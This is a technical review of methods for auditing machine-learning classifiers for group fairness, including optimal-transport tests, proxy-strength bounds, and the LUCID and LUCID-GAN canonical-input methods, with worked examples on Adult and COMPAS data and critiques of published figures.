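A test can avoid the zero-weight false alarm by counting only the differences that affect the model's output. *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues, 2021) does this with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. The test measures how far the data must move before a given classifier counts as fair. Auditors also use optimal transport to match individuals across groups.

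The test applies to a logistic classifier $h$, which outputs a probability and doesn't receive the protected attribute. The fairness criterion is a softened form of equal opportunity, with average probabilities in place of approval rates:

$$E[h(X)\mid Y=1,G=a]=E[h(X)\mid Y=1,G=b].$$

The auditor takes a sample of $N$ people and finds the distribution nearest to it that meets this criterion. People's features may change, but their groups and labels may not. The distance is a version of the Wasserstein distance based on squared movements, so one long move counts for more than several short ones with the same total length. The test statistic is $N$ times the squared distance. If the classifier is fair in the whole population, this statistic follows a multiple of a chi-squared distribution in large samples, and the auditor uses that distribution to set the cutoff for rejecting fairness.

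The solution also shows how the input data would have to change. Only the data for people with the favourable label change, because the criterion covers only them. With straight-line distance, each person's data shift along the direction set by the model's weights, and the two groups shift in opposite directions along it, so a feature with zero weight doesn't change, however much it differs between groups.

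Taskesen and colleagues checked the test on simulated data for which the classifier was fair. At the 5% level, it wrongly rejected fairness in 0.7% of trials with 100 people and about 4% with 500 or 1,000. In small samples, then, it rejects fairness less often than it should. They then trained classifiers on COMPAS data with different amounts of regularisation, a penalty that shrinks the model's weights. The test rejected fairness for all but the most heavily regularised classifiers, which were also less accurate.

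That apparent improvement came from the softened criterion. As Si, Murthy and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections*, shrinking all the weights in proportion pulls every probability towards 0.5 but leaves everyone on the same side of it. The groups' average probabilities become nearly equal while the decisions stay the same. They built a version of the test that uses the actual decisions and works with other kinds of classifier. On COMPAS, this version still rejected fairness under strong regularisation.

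Using decisions also changes whose data the test alters. If a lender approves 80 of 100 creditworthy men and 70 of 100 creditworthy women, the smallest change to the data that equalizes these rates might be to raise the incomes of a few women who narrowly missed approval and lower those of a few men who narrowly got it. Si and colleagues applied their equal opportunity test to 1,000 random splits of the COMPAS data. The test rejected an ordinary classifier in every split and one trained to be fair in 16.6% of them, whereas it should reject an exactly fair classifier only about 5% of the time.

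Because these tests involve the model, they need more than an input test does, including true labels that the auditor is willing to trust. Taskesen and colleagues add that the result can depend on how the auditor measures distance between people, and that nobody should be allowed to adjust this measure to get a favourable one.

### Warnings before a model exists

A plain input test can be run before anyone has built a model, and its result limits how unequal any future model can be. Suppose a classifier approves a share $r_A$ of group A and a smaller share $r_B$ of group B. Use its decisions to guess group, with "approved" meaning A. The guess is wrong for $1-r_A$ of group A and $r_B$ of group B, so the average of the two error rates, called the balanced error, is

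$$e=\frac{1-(r_A-r_B)}{2}.$$

The gap in positivity rates is therefore $1-2e$. If no classifier can predict group from the features with a balanced error below 0.45, no decision rule based on those features can have a gap above 10 percentage points.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) connects the error in predicting group to the 80% rule. If a lender fails the rule, $r_B\le 0.8\,r_A$, so the gap between its approval rates is at least $r_B/4$ and the balanced error of predicting group from its decisions is at most $1/2-r_B/8$. The first lender approved 32% of group B, so its limit is 0.46. Its decisions predict group with a balanced error of 0.41, which is under the limit because the lender fails the rule. If no classifier could predict group from the lender's features with a balanced error of 0.46 or less, any lender that used the same features and approved 32% of group B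 would pass.

This guarantee has two weaknesses. The auditor can try only some classifiers, so a better one may exist. The limit also depends on the approval rate, which nobody knows in advance. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) points out that a high balanced error alone doesn't rule out disparate impact. For example, a lender that approves 1% of men and no women has a balanced error of 0.495.

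The limit describes the worst possible model, and an ordinary model may fall far short of it. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) studied which faults in the data lead to unfair models. Using seven datasets, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data in one experiment, and changed some or all of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the other. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times. They also measured the strength of the proxies by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the other features, which is the classifier two-sample test again.

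The table gives the proxy AUC and the average gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. The models are logistic regressions, except on the two medical image datasets, where they are neural networks.

| Data and protected attribute | Proxy AUC | Gap, original data | Group removed from training | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
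| Adult, sex | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime rates of US communities, race | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Folktables employment, race | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German Credit, age | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
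| Skin images, skin type | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

All eight cases violate independence, so an auditor learns very little from finding that the groups differ, and more from the size of the AUC. The four cases with the strongest proxies had the largest gaps when all the labels were changed, while COMPAS and folktables, which have the weakest, showed no significant increase. Strong proxies let a model identify the disadvantaged group and learn that its labels are worse. With weak proxies, the false labels lower the true positive rates of both groups. Eight cases are few, but Ceccon and colleagues also removed the strongest proxies from Adult and folktables one by one, and the changed labels then did less damage.

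Removing the disadvantaged group from training significantly widened the gap in only two cases, Adult by sex and the chest X-rays. This small effect probably depends on features predicting outcomes in similar ways for both groups, unlike savings in the example above. Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that leaving the group out may be better than including it if labels are slightly biased, but the evidence for that is thin. With 20% of labels changed, leaving the group out reduced the gap in six of the eight cases, but the reduction was larger than its standard deviation only for marital status. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

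Based on this work, they propose a "data bias profile", three numbers that a developer can compute for any labelled dataset. The first is the difference between the groups' shares of the data, and the second is the proxy AUC. The third, separation difference, is meant to detect biased labels. To compute it, the developer trains an ordinary model on the labels and averages two differences. One is the model's AUC within the advantaged group minus its AUC within the disadvantaged group. The other is how often the model ranks a creditworthy person from the advantaged group above an uncreditworthy person from the disadvantaged group, minus the same figure with the groups swapped.

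In tests, each number rose with the fault it was designed to detect and stayed fairly flat otherwise, although separation difference barely moved on COMPAS. The profiles also helped predict which remedy would work. Dropping the strongest proxy made models much fairer between marital-status groups on Adult, where the profile showed strong proxies, but made almost no difference on folktables.

Separation difference is the least convincing of the three. The second lender from the discussion of thresholds had scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, which were exactly right for both groups. Its labels are unbiased by construction, yet its separation difference is 0.12 (counting ties as half), only because more people in group A have high scores. Ceccon and colleagues offer no threshold for an acceptable value, and they concede that it may be impossible to tell biased data from data that accurately record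 a difference between groups. A high value gives a developer reason to investigate how the labels were made, by asking who decided that an applicant had defaulted or a patient was ill.

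## Canonical inputs found by gradient descent

LUCID (Locating Unfairness through Canonical Inverse Design), a method by Mazijn and colleagues, audits a model without data about real people, whereas an input-distribution test uses such data and needs no model. The auditor starts from random numbers and uses the model's gradients to build a large collection of canonical inputs, called a canonical set, then counts how many of these artificial applicants are men, women, black, white and so on.

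Such an audit can detect discrimination that the other methods miss. The lender that subtracts one point from every woman's credit score passes an input-distribution test, but its canonical inputs would be nearly all men. The method would also distinguish the two lenders with identical statistics, because only the first adds points for an applicant's home language. *Black Box Revelation* (Mazijn, 2023) argues that fairness research should generally shift towards equality of treatment, mainly through audits of this kind.

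### From images to tables

Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the network's errors on a fixed set of training examples. Activation maximisation uses the same mathematics, but holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to make a chosen output as high as possible.

Mazijn and colleagues trace the technique to 2014 work on image classifiers by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman. Google engineers released a well-known early version, DeepDream, in 2015. When they started from random noise and maximised the output "dog", they got pictures crowded with legs, ears and noses, merged in ways not seen in any animal. The pictures showed which visual details raised the "dog" score.

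They also showed a weakness of the technique, which is that gradient descent can end at an input that gets a near-perfect score but resembles nothing real. A classifier learns to separate its training examples, and nothing in its training forces it to give low scores to inputs unlike any of them. *LUCID–GAN* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2023) explains that the region where a classifier is highly confident of a class is often much larger than the region that the training examples occupy.

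An auditor can learn a lot from a single generated image but very little from a single generated loan applicant, since much of the application is left over from the random start. With tabular data, however, the auditor can count attributes across many generated applicants. If half of the applicants were men at the random start and 90% are men after gradient descent, the model's gradients must have caused the change.

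### The algorithm

A neural network can't process the word "female", so developers give each category its own slot in the input. A woman has 0 in the "male" slot and 1 in the "female" slot. This is one-hot encoding, and it turns the Adult data into about 105 numbers per person. LUCID then works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs, with a random number between 0 and 1 in every slot.
2. Compute the model's score for each input, and the loss, which measures how far the score is from the preferred output (for example, "approve" with probability 1).
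3. Change the input slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, leaving the model's weights alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each input has taken 200 steps.
5. Format the categories. For each feature, put 1 in the slot with the highest value and 0 in the others.
6. Compare the distribution of each protected feature with its uniform start.

Each step changes an input $x$ to

$$x-\alpha\,\nabla_x\,\ell,$$

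where $\ell$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which Mazijn and colleagues set at 0.1. They chose a uniform start partly because it works when the training data are secret, and partly because the training data may themselves reflect discrimination. They put no limits on numerical features such as age, reasoning that the size of a shift is informative even when the final value is impossible.

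An auditor can also generate a canonical set for refusal to see what counts against an applicant. The published experiments generate sets only for the favourable outcome.

### A logistic model worked through

The method is easiest to understand on a logistic model, whose score is $s=1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)})$. The loss for the preferred output is $-\ln s$, and its gradient with respect to the input is $-(1-s)\,w$. Each step therefore adds

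$$\alpha\,(1-s)\,w$$

to the input. Every slot moves in proportion to its own weight, and all movement slows down as the score approaches 1. Let $T$ be the sum of $\alpha(1-s)$ over all the steps. By the end, the "male" slot has moved by $T\,w_{\text{male}}$ and the "female" slot by $T\,w_{\text{female}}$.

The formatted input is a man if the "male" slot ends up higher. The two slots started at independent random values between 0 and 1, so what matters is how far the first has gained on the second:

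$$t=T\,(w_{\text{male}}-w_{\text{female}}).$$

The input ends up female only if its "female" slot started more than $t$ above its "male" slot. Plotted in a unit square, the starting values for which this happens form a triangle with two sides of length $1-t$. Its area is $(1-t)^2/2$, so for $t$ between 0 and 1 the share of men is

$$1-\frac{(1-t)^2}{2}.$$

Half the inputs are men at $t=0$, 68% at $t=0.2$, and all of them at $t=1$ and above. Because $T$ depends on an input's starting score, a full canonical set averages over inputs that have moved by different amounts.

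The formula shows that the imbalance depends on more than how the model treats sex. Suppose a model's only features are sex and education, and its weights for sex are 0.5 for men and −0.5 for women. A man then has about 2.7 times the odds of approval of an otherwise identical woman. The table shows how inputs that start with a score of 0.5 change under the published settings.

| Weight on education | Score after 200 steps | $t$ | Share of men |
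|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.2 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.24 | 71% |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.08 | 57% |

All three models discriminate equally against women, measured in odds. But when education has a large weight, a small rise in education pushes the score almost to 1. The factor $1-s$ is then close to zero, so the sex slots stop after moving only a little. A strong feature can thus hide the model's use of a protected feature.

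The result also depends on the length of the search. In the model with an education weight of 5, the share of men is 64% after 20 steps, 71% after 200 and 78% after 2,000. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the lowest that Mazijn and colleagues tried, it would be 51% after 200 steps. *Exposing Algorithmic Bias through Inverse Design* (Mazijn, Prunkl and colleagues, 2022), a workshop version of the work, reports that categories don't change at all when the learning rate is very small. An auditor who picked such a rate would find every protected feature nearly uniform, whatever the model did.

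Mazijn and colleagues acknowledge that these choices influence the canonical set but call the method itself agnostic to them. The algorithm does run with any settings, but the verdict depends on which ones are used. Even limiting age and education to realistic values would change the result, because once those features reach their limits, only the remaining ones can raise the score.

The default settings in the team's software, canonical_sets, differ from the paper's. It draws 100 inputs and starts each slot between −1 and 1. This range is twice as wide as the paper's, which halves the effect of a given movement, so $t=0.2$ would produce 60% men instead of 68%. PyTorch's cross-entropy loss is designed for raw scores, so the PyTorch code also takes different steps if the classifier outputs probabilities, as the one in the package's example does. For a logistic model, the step would then shrink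 towards zero at low scores as well as high ones. An input that starts with a score of 0.003 would take a first step more than 200 times smaller than the algorithm specifies.

An auditor who has the gradients of a logistic model does not need this search, because they could read the weights for men and women directly. LUCID is meant for networks with hidden layers, where no single weight describes the effect of sex and the gradient changes as the input moves. The exact formula does not apply to these networks, but the same loss still stops the search once the score is high, so the masking problem remains.

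### How large an imbalance counts

Mazijn and colleagues judge the canonical sets from histograms with error bars and don't report a significance test. A test for sex would be easy to add. If a model treats men and women identically, the share of men among 1,000 inputs will fall between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. With the software's default of 100 inputs, the range is 40% to 60%, so an auditor could dismiss the 57% in the table above as chance.

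A significance test would not show whether an imbalance is large enough to matter, though, because an auditor can generate as many canonical inputs as they like, and in a large enough sample even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The auditor has to decide how large an imbalance is unacceptable. The share of men is a poor basis for that decision, since it can range from 57% to 100% for models that penalise women equally.

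### Results on Adult and COMPAS

Mazijn and colleagues tested LUCID on small neural networks. The Adult network in the workshop version had three hidden layers and classified 85.1% of people correctly. In its canonical set, sex, marital status and relationship moved away from their uniform starting distributions, while race stayed uniform. Age, education and weekly working hours all rose, as one would expect for a model that predicts high income.

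The canonical set and the output metrics ranked some categories differently. "Wife" came first among relationships by both methods. But "husband" had the second-highest positivity rate, at 38.6%, while "not in family" was the second most common relationship in the canonical set, despite a positivity rate of only 4.2%. For marital status, ordinary married people were more common in the canonical set than those married to someone in the armed forces, but had a lower positivity rate.

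Mazijn and colleagues offer several reasons for such differences. The metrics count everyone above the decision threshold, while canonical inputs have extremely high scores. The metrics are also unreliable for tiny categories such as military spouses. Another possible reason is that nearly all husbands are married, so a network can predict their incomes equally well by giving weight to "husband", "married" or a mixture of the two. The canonical set depends on which of these the network learned, so another training run might produce a different ranking.

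On COMPAS, where the preferred output is a prediction of no reoffending, the distributions of race and sex both moved away from uniform, with women and Asian people becoming more common. Mazijn and colleagues describe the output metrics as broadly similar, but the metrics they print for COMPAS can't be right. They report a positivity rate of 100% and a true positive rate of 71.4% for Asian defendants. If every Asian defendant received the favourable prediction, the true positive rate must also be 100%.

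The figures for sex and race are also inconsistent. The positivity rate is 76.8% for men and 90.8% for women, so the overall rate must be at least 76.8%. But the figures for race imply a lower overall rate, because the rate for African Americans, the largest racial group in the data, is 45.3%, and only two small groups exceed 76.8%. The direction of the result is better supported. Algaba and colleagues trained a different COMPAS classifier and also found a higher positivity rate for women (62.7%) than for men (53.6%). Asian defendants again had the highest rate of any racial group, but there were too few of them to draw a conclusion.

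### The disagreement about race

The most interesting claim in the Adult experiment is that output metrics showed a racial bias and the canonical set did not. Mazijn and colleagues report that, by these metrics, the classifier favoured white people and American Indians. However, the race figures in both the workshop version and the 2022 preprint are copies of the figures for family relationships.

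| Racial group | Printed positivity rate | Printed true positive rate | Relationship with the same two figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 47.7% | 75.0% | Wife |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.6% | 29.5% | Own child |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 38.6% | 62.4% | Husband |
| Black | 0.6% | 13.3% | Other relative |
| Other | 4.2% | 34.0% | Not in family |

Arithmetic rules out the possibility that the ten identical numbers are a coincidence. The same table gives positivity rates of 24.7% for men and 8.0% for women, so at most 24.7% of everyone in the test can have received a favourable prediction. White people make up about 85% of the Adult data, so if 47.7% of them had received one, they alone would have brought the overall rate to about 40%.

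The printed figures are therefore no evidence of a disagreement about race, although there may well have been one. The Adult classifier that Algaba and colleagues trained had positivity rates of 29.7% for Asian people, 26.0% for white people, 12.8% for American Indians and 11.9% for black people. If the original network behaved similarly, it had a gap of about 14 percentage points between white and black people along with a uniform canonical set, and the apparent advantage for American Indians was not real.

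This combination could have two explanations. The network might ignore race and give white people higher scores because of their education, marital status or working hours. Both audits would then be correct, one about the outcome and the other about the direct use of race. Or the network might use race, but other features raised the score so quickly that the race slots barely moved. The published canonical set isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

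An auditor could hold the other features fixed and let only the race slots vary. In the logistic model with an education weight of 10, holding education fixed raises the share of men from 57% to 100%. The auditor could also change the recorded race on actual applications and see whether the scores change, which doesn't require canonical inputs.

### Applicants who could not exist

Gradient descent changes each feature without regard to the others, so it can produce unrealistic canonical inputs. One input in the worked example in canonical_sets' *LUCID PyTorch* is a widowed man whose relationship is "wife". He is 97.5 years old, belongs to the armed forces while working for a private employer, and has an education level of 18.1 on a scale that ends at 16. The input's score rose from 0.05 to 0.995 during the search.

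That score was calculated while the categories were still fractions. During the search, an input can be both 0.9 male and 0.8 female, and can belong partly to several occupations. Formatting gives it a single sex and occupation, which changes its score. The widower's score fell to 0.83. The score of a second input, a female "husband", fell from 0.996 to 0.47, so the model would reject an applicant that the audit counts as very highly rated. Mazijn and colleagues report a smaller drop in one of their own runs, where every formatted input still had a favourable prediction at a learning rate of 0.5.

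The example also shows how slowly categories change. It prints the start and end of four canonical inputs. Relationship changed in three, but sex and race changed in none. Algaba and colleagues suggest this is because a small change to age or working hours always remains in the finished input, while a small change to a category slot is lost at formatting unless that slot's value becomes the largest. When they ran LUCID on their own classifiers, it often produced unrealistic numerical values and showed weaker preferences among categories than their newer method did.

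Unrealistic inputs can still be informative, because a network that rates an impossible man above an equally impossible woman is responding to sex. But it may respond differently to actual applicants, the only kind it was trained to handle. A bias that appears only with impossible applicants may never affect anyone. Unrealistic inputs can also miss a bias that does affect people. If a lender treats very rich men and women alike but holds women with middling incomes to a stricter standard, inputs that start with high incomes would show little or no preference for men.

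### What the method can't see

A canonical set contains only the features that the model receives. If a lender deletes race and relies on postcode, the canonical set will show which postcodes the model favours, but the auditor would need other data to find out the racial makeup of those postcodes.

Including the protected attribute doesn't fully solve the problem, because the random start removes the links between features. Suppose a logistic model gives no weight to sex and a large weight to "husband". Its canonical set will contain many husbands, about half of them women. The sex histogram will look balanced, but the model will favour men in practice. LUCID therefore measures direct reliance on a protected feature much better than the effect of proxies, and a flat histogram for race or sex doesn't rebut a claim of indirect discrimination.

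Finally, the method requires a model with useful gradients, which excludes decision trees and the many systems built from them. A tree might approve everyone who earns more than $40,000. Raising an applicant's income from $30,000 to $30,001 doesn't change the tree's output, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate how to adjust the input. Algaba and colleagues note that such models are very effective on tabular data, the only kind for which LUCID is designed.

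Even for a neural network, the auditor needs the weights or another way to get gradients. An auditor with only black-box access could estimate each gradient by changing the slots one at a time. For an input with 105 slots, that takes 106 queries per step, or about 21 million for 1,000 inputs and 200 steps. The system would also have to accept applicants who are partly male and partly female. LUCID–GAN avoids both problems by training a generative model on ordinary records and the scores they receive.

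## Canonical inputs produced by a generative model

The generative model in LUCID–GAN learns from real records to produce new ones like them. Algaba and colleagues use it to generate applicants with a score of 1 or 0. The auditor needs only the classifier's outputs, so the method works for decision trees as well as neural networks. The applicants also look far more realistic than those from LUCID, which produced a 97-year-old male listed as a "wife".

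Gradient descent shows how the classifier responds when an input changes, while LUCID-GAN describes the people who received high and low scores. That description is close to what demographic parity already measures.

### The generator and the critic

LUCID–GAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of system best known for photographs of people who don't exist. It consists of two neural networks that compete during training. The generator turns random numbers into a synthetic record. The critic $D$ assigns a number to every record, and its training maximises the difference

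$$E[D(\text{real})]-E[D(\text{synthetic})].$$

With a penalty that keeps $D$ from changing too steeply, the largest possible difference approximates the Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic records. Training the generator reduces that difference.

Algaba and colleagues adapted an existing design called CTGAN (Conditional Tabular GAN), which handles tables that mix numbers and categories. Their main change was to add the audited classifier's score. Training repeats these steps:

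1. Pick a categorical feature at random, then one of its categories, such as "female".
2. Draw a real record in that category from the test data, along with the classifier's score for it.
3. Feed the generator random numbers, the category and the score, and collect its synthetic record.
4. Show the critic the real and synthetic records, each with its category and score.
5. Adjust both networks, penalising the generator if its record is not in the chosen category.

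Step 1 picks categories in proportion to the logarithm of their size. A category with 10,000 people therefore comes up about twice as often as one with 100, instead of 100 times as often, so the generator trains more on rare groups.

After training, the auditor generates 1,000 inputs with the score set to 1, called the positive canonical set, and another 1,000 with the score set to 0, called the negative canonical set. The auditor has to compare the two sets because the generator imitates the makeup of its training data. In the Adult data as prepared by Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Internal Data*, 67.5% of the people are men. If a classifier's scores were unrelated to sex, both sets would contain about two men for every woman. An auditor who saw only the positive set might mistake that ratio for bias toward men.

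The protected attribute doesn't have to be one of the classifier's inputs. The auditor can add a column for race to the test records, and the generator will learn to produce race with the other features. If a lender relies on postcodes that differ by race, the racial makeup of the two sets should differ. However, the auditor must know the race of each person in the test data. Anyone who has that column and the classifier's decisions can calculate demographic parity directly.

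### Experiments with and without race and sex

Algaba and colleagues audited two neural networks, one for Adult (83.9% accuracy) and one for COMPAS (64.0%). Both received race and sex as inputs. On Adult, the positivity rate was 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. The positive canonical set for Adult contained many white husbands. On COMPAS, the positivity rate was 53.6% for men and 62.7% for women.

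Algaba and colleagues call this an experiment on direct discrimination, but the method can't show that a classifier discriminates directly, because one that ignored sex and relied on proxies could produce similar sets.

They also conclude that both classifiers satisfied equal opportunity for men and women. For COMPAS, that conclusion depends on printed true positive rates of about 39% for each sex, which don't fit the rest of the results. Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked analysis of ProPublica's data, counts 6,172 defendants, of whom 54.5% did not reoffend within two years. Given that share, a true positive rate of 39% and the positivity rates above, the classifier would be right only about 33% of the time. If the printed figures are really false positive rates, its accuracy would be 65%, close to the reported 64.0%.

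Algaba and colleagues then retrained both classifiers without race and sex, which barely changed their accuracy. On Adult, the canonical sets still differed by race and sex. On COMPAS, the sex difference almost vanished, while the race difference stayed much the same. The researchers suggest that the original COMPAS classifier discriminated by sex directly, and by race both directly and through proxies.

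The finding about sex is weaker than it looks because, according to the paper, the retrained classifiers had similar positivity rates to the originals. If women still received the favourable prediction about nine percentage points more often than men, the sets should still have differed by sex, though only slightly. Women are 19% of the defendants in Responsibly's count, so they would be about 22% of people with a favourable prediction and 16% of those without one. A modest error in the generator could hide this six-point difference. It would be less likely to hide the corresponding difference for African Americans, which is about 13 points.

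An outside auditor would also struggle to repeat the experiment, since it requires retraining the classifier.

### Wives, husbands and Bayes' rule

Algaba and colleagues argue that LUCID-GAN and output metrics give different insights. Their main example is the relationship feature in the Adult dataset, where wives have a higher positivity rate than husbands (47.0% versus 45.6%) but the canonical sets show a strong preference for husbands.

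To see whether these results conflict, suppose first that the two sets contained actual people, divided by the classifier's ordinary decision threshold. Bayes' rule gives group $g$'s share of the people with a favourable decision:

$$P(G=g\mid \hat{Y}=1)=\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1\mid G=g)\,P(G=g)}{P(\hat{Y}=1)}.$$

The same formula holds for $\hat{Y}=0$. Dividing one by the other cancels the group's size:

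$$\frac{P(G=g\mid \hat{Y}=1)}{P(G=g\mid \hat{Y}=0)}=\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1\mid G=g)\,/\,P(\hat{Y}=0\mid G=g)}{P(\hat{Y}=1)\,/\,P(\hat{Y}=0)}.$$

A group's share of the positive set divided by its share of the negative set equals the group's odds of a favourable decision divided by the overall odds. Because the overall odds are the same for every group and odds rise with the positivity rate, this ratio ranks groups in the same order as their positivity rates. It equals 1 for every group only when demographic parity holds.

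The table applies the formula to the published rates. Weighting the rates for men and women by group size gives overall positivity rates of about 24.6% on Adult and 55.3% on COMPAS.

| Group | Positivity rate | Expected share of positives ÷ share of negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, wives | 47.0% | 2.72 |
| Adult, husbands | 45.6% | 2.57 |
| Adult, men | 31.0% | 1.38 |
| Adult, women | 11.3% | 0.39 |
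| COMPAS, women | 62.7% | 1.36 |
| COMPAS, men | 53.6% | 0.93 |
| COMPAS, Caucasian | 61.9% | 1.31 |
| COMPAS, African American | 49.2% | 0.78 |

By this measure, wives should rank slightly above husbands. Group size is the simplest explanation for the apparent preference for husbands. About 40% of the people in Adult are husbands and 5% are wives. Husbands would therefore make up 29% of the negative set and 74% of the positive set, while wives would make up 3.5% and 9.6%. On a bar chart, the husbands' rise of 45 percentage points looks like a much stronger preference than the wives' rise of six, although the wives' share grows by a slightly larger factor.

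As with LUCID, the use of extreme scores could also produce a real difference. Say 46 of every 100 husbands and 47 of every 100 wives score above 0.5, but 20 of the husbands and only 10 of the wives score above 0.95. If equal shares of both groups score near 0, the canonical sets would correctly favour husbands. The positivity rate can't reveal this difference, but an auditor could find it by counting real people with very high and very low scores. A difference in extreme scores also provides little information about applicants near the threshold, whose outcomes are most likely to change if the classifier treats their group differently.

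On COMPAS, few defendants may have scores near 0 or 1. If the classifier's scores were calibrated, an accuracy of 64% would mean that the outcome it rated more likely had an average probability of 0.64. At most 28% of defendants could then have scores of exactly 0 or 1, and only if everyone else scored 0.5. Very few scores probably come close to either extreme, so the generator has to extrapolate there.

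The last possibility is that the generator produces the wrong proportions. The current canonical_sets code has a likely source of such errors. During training, the generator always receives one chosen category, but when an auditor requests canonical inputs, every category slot is zero by default, an input the generator was never trained on. An alternative setting chooses categories at their frequency in the whole dataset, even when the auditor has fixed the score at 1. That would sometimes force women into the positive set at their overall frequency, making the two sets look more alike than they should.

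The histograms aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but an auditor with the test data could do so. The ratio for real people on either side of the threshold shows the result a demographic parity test would give, and the ratio for real people with extreme scores shows whether the extremes differ from the rest. Any remaining disagreement with the canonical sets is generator error. The auditor should also run the classifier on the canonical inputs, since an applicant generated for a score of 1 might receive 0.7.

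### Joint patterns and rare combinations

A canonical set contains whole records, so it shows which features appear together, whereas a positivity rate describes one group at a time. For example, an auditor can see that "male", "married" and "husband" tend to appear together among highly rated people and investigate whether the classifier uses one as a proxy for another. The pattern alone doesn't establish that it does, because husbands are men and the same features would appear together in a table of real applicants.

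Algaba and colleagues think canonical inputs are most promising for combinations of attributes too rare to measure reliably. They generated 1,000 male and 1,000 female profiles with favourable predictions and compared the racial makeup of the two sets. On the Adult dataset, 98% of the men and 93% of the women were white. When they also fixed marital status as "married", 99% of the men and 100% of the women were white. They interpret the first result as possible discrimination against white women, which disappears among married people.

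These figures can't support that conclusion. Every generated person has a favourable prediction by design, so the shares show the racial makeup of each set and not how often white women receive favourable predictions. The experiment also leaves out the negative sets, which Algaba and colleagues say an auditor needs. Without them, an auditor can't rule out that the five-point difference reflects the racial makeup of men and women in the data.

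The COMPAS results can be checked against the number of real women in the data. The table compares the women in Responsibly's count with those generated for a score of 1.

| Race | Share of 1,175 real women | Share of 1,000 generated women |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 46.7% | 33% |
| Caucasian | 41.0% | 34% |
| Hispanic | 7.0% | 19% |
| Other | 4.9% | 10% |
| Asian | 0.2% | 3% |
| Native American | 0.2% | 1% |

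The classifier gave a favourable prediction to 62.7% of women. Even if every Hispanic woman had received one, Hispanic women would make up only about 11% of the women with favourable predictions, well below 19%. Their share could be higher among the most extreme scores, but any such estimate would be based on very little data. The generator learned from a fifth of the COMPAS data, which would contain about 16 Hispanic women. The full file has two Asian women, so the roughly 30 in the canonical set are based on at most two real people, and quite possibly on none. For a combination this rare, the generator fills in the details using patterns from the data on women and on Asian men.

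### How faithfully generators reproduce small groups

Tests of CTGAN, the design behind LUCID–GAN, suggest that errors of this kind are common. Ramineni and colleagues trained it on 70% of each dataset, generated synthetic people, and used them to audit a decision tree. They compared the resulting fairness metrics with those for real people. Their baseline was a generator that draws each feature independently, ignoring all relationships between features. The table shows the error in the ratio of positivity rates between groups.

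| Dataset and generator | Error, sex | Error, race |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, CTGAN | 0.048 | 0.003 |
| Adult, independent features | 0.669 | 0.390 |
| COMPAS, CTGAN | 0.351 | 0.212 |
| COMPAS, independent features | 0.138 | 0.211 |

CTGAN did well on Adult, but on COMPAS it was no better than the independent generator for race and much worse for sex. An error of 0.351 could make perfect parity look like a ratio of 0.65, which fails the 80% rule. Ramineni and colleagues used about 3,700 COMPAS records for training, roughly three times as many as LUCID–GAN would have had.

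CTGAN also gets simple proportions wrong. *Hierarchical Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2026) reports that CTGAN's category shares on Adult are off by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for independent sampling. Ramineni and colleagues found an average error of 9 points on COMPAS. If the errors are the same in both canonical sets, much of the error cancels when the auditor compares the sets. If the errors differ, they could easily hide the six-point sex difference expected on COMPAS, or create a false one.

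GANs and other generators tend to reproduce the data of small groups least accurately. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) tested generators that represent the relationships between features as a graph, using nearly 490,000 American Community Survey records with about ten white people for every black person. Every generator reproduced the data of black people less accurately. For AIM, one of the best, the average error for pairs of features was about 3 percentage points for white men and women and 11 to 12 points for black men and women.

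Experiments on artificial data pointed to two causes. A generator has fewer examples to learn from when a group is small, and it may be too simple for a group whose features are related in more complicated ways. When one group had both disadvantages, the errors were even larger, partly because some generators used a structure that suited the majority. Training a separate generator for each group cut AIM's error for black people to about 3 points. This worked badly when the researchers added a lot of random noise to protect privacy, because the same amount of noise distorts a small group's data more.

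A generative model that reproduces real data poorly can make a biased classifier look fair. Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, audited a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on real and synthetic Adult data. The gap in positivity rates between men and women was 19.3 percentage points on the real data and averaged 1.1 points across 100 synthetic datasets. On COMPAS, the gap fell from 13.1 to 8.1 points. Yuan and Wang conclude that synthetic data generally preserve fairness properties, because the average error across six metrics was below 0.1. But an auditor who used only the synthetic Adult data would have cleared the classifier. Their generator kept only the strongest links between pairs of features and added privacy noise, which probably weakened the connection between sex and the features the classifier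 used.

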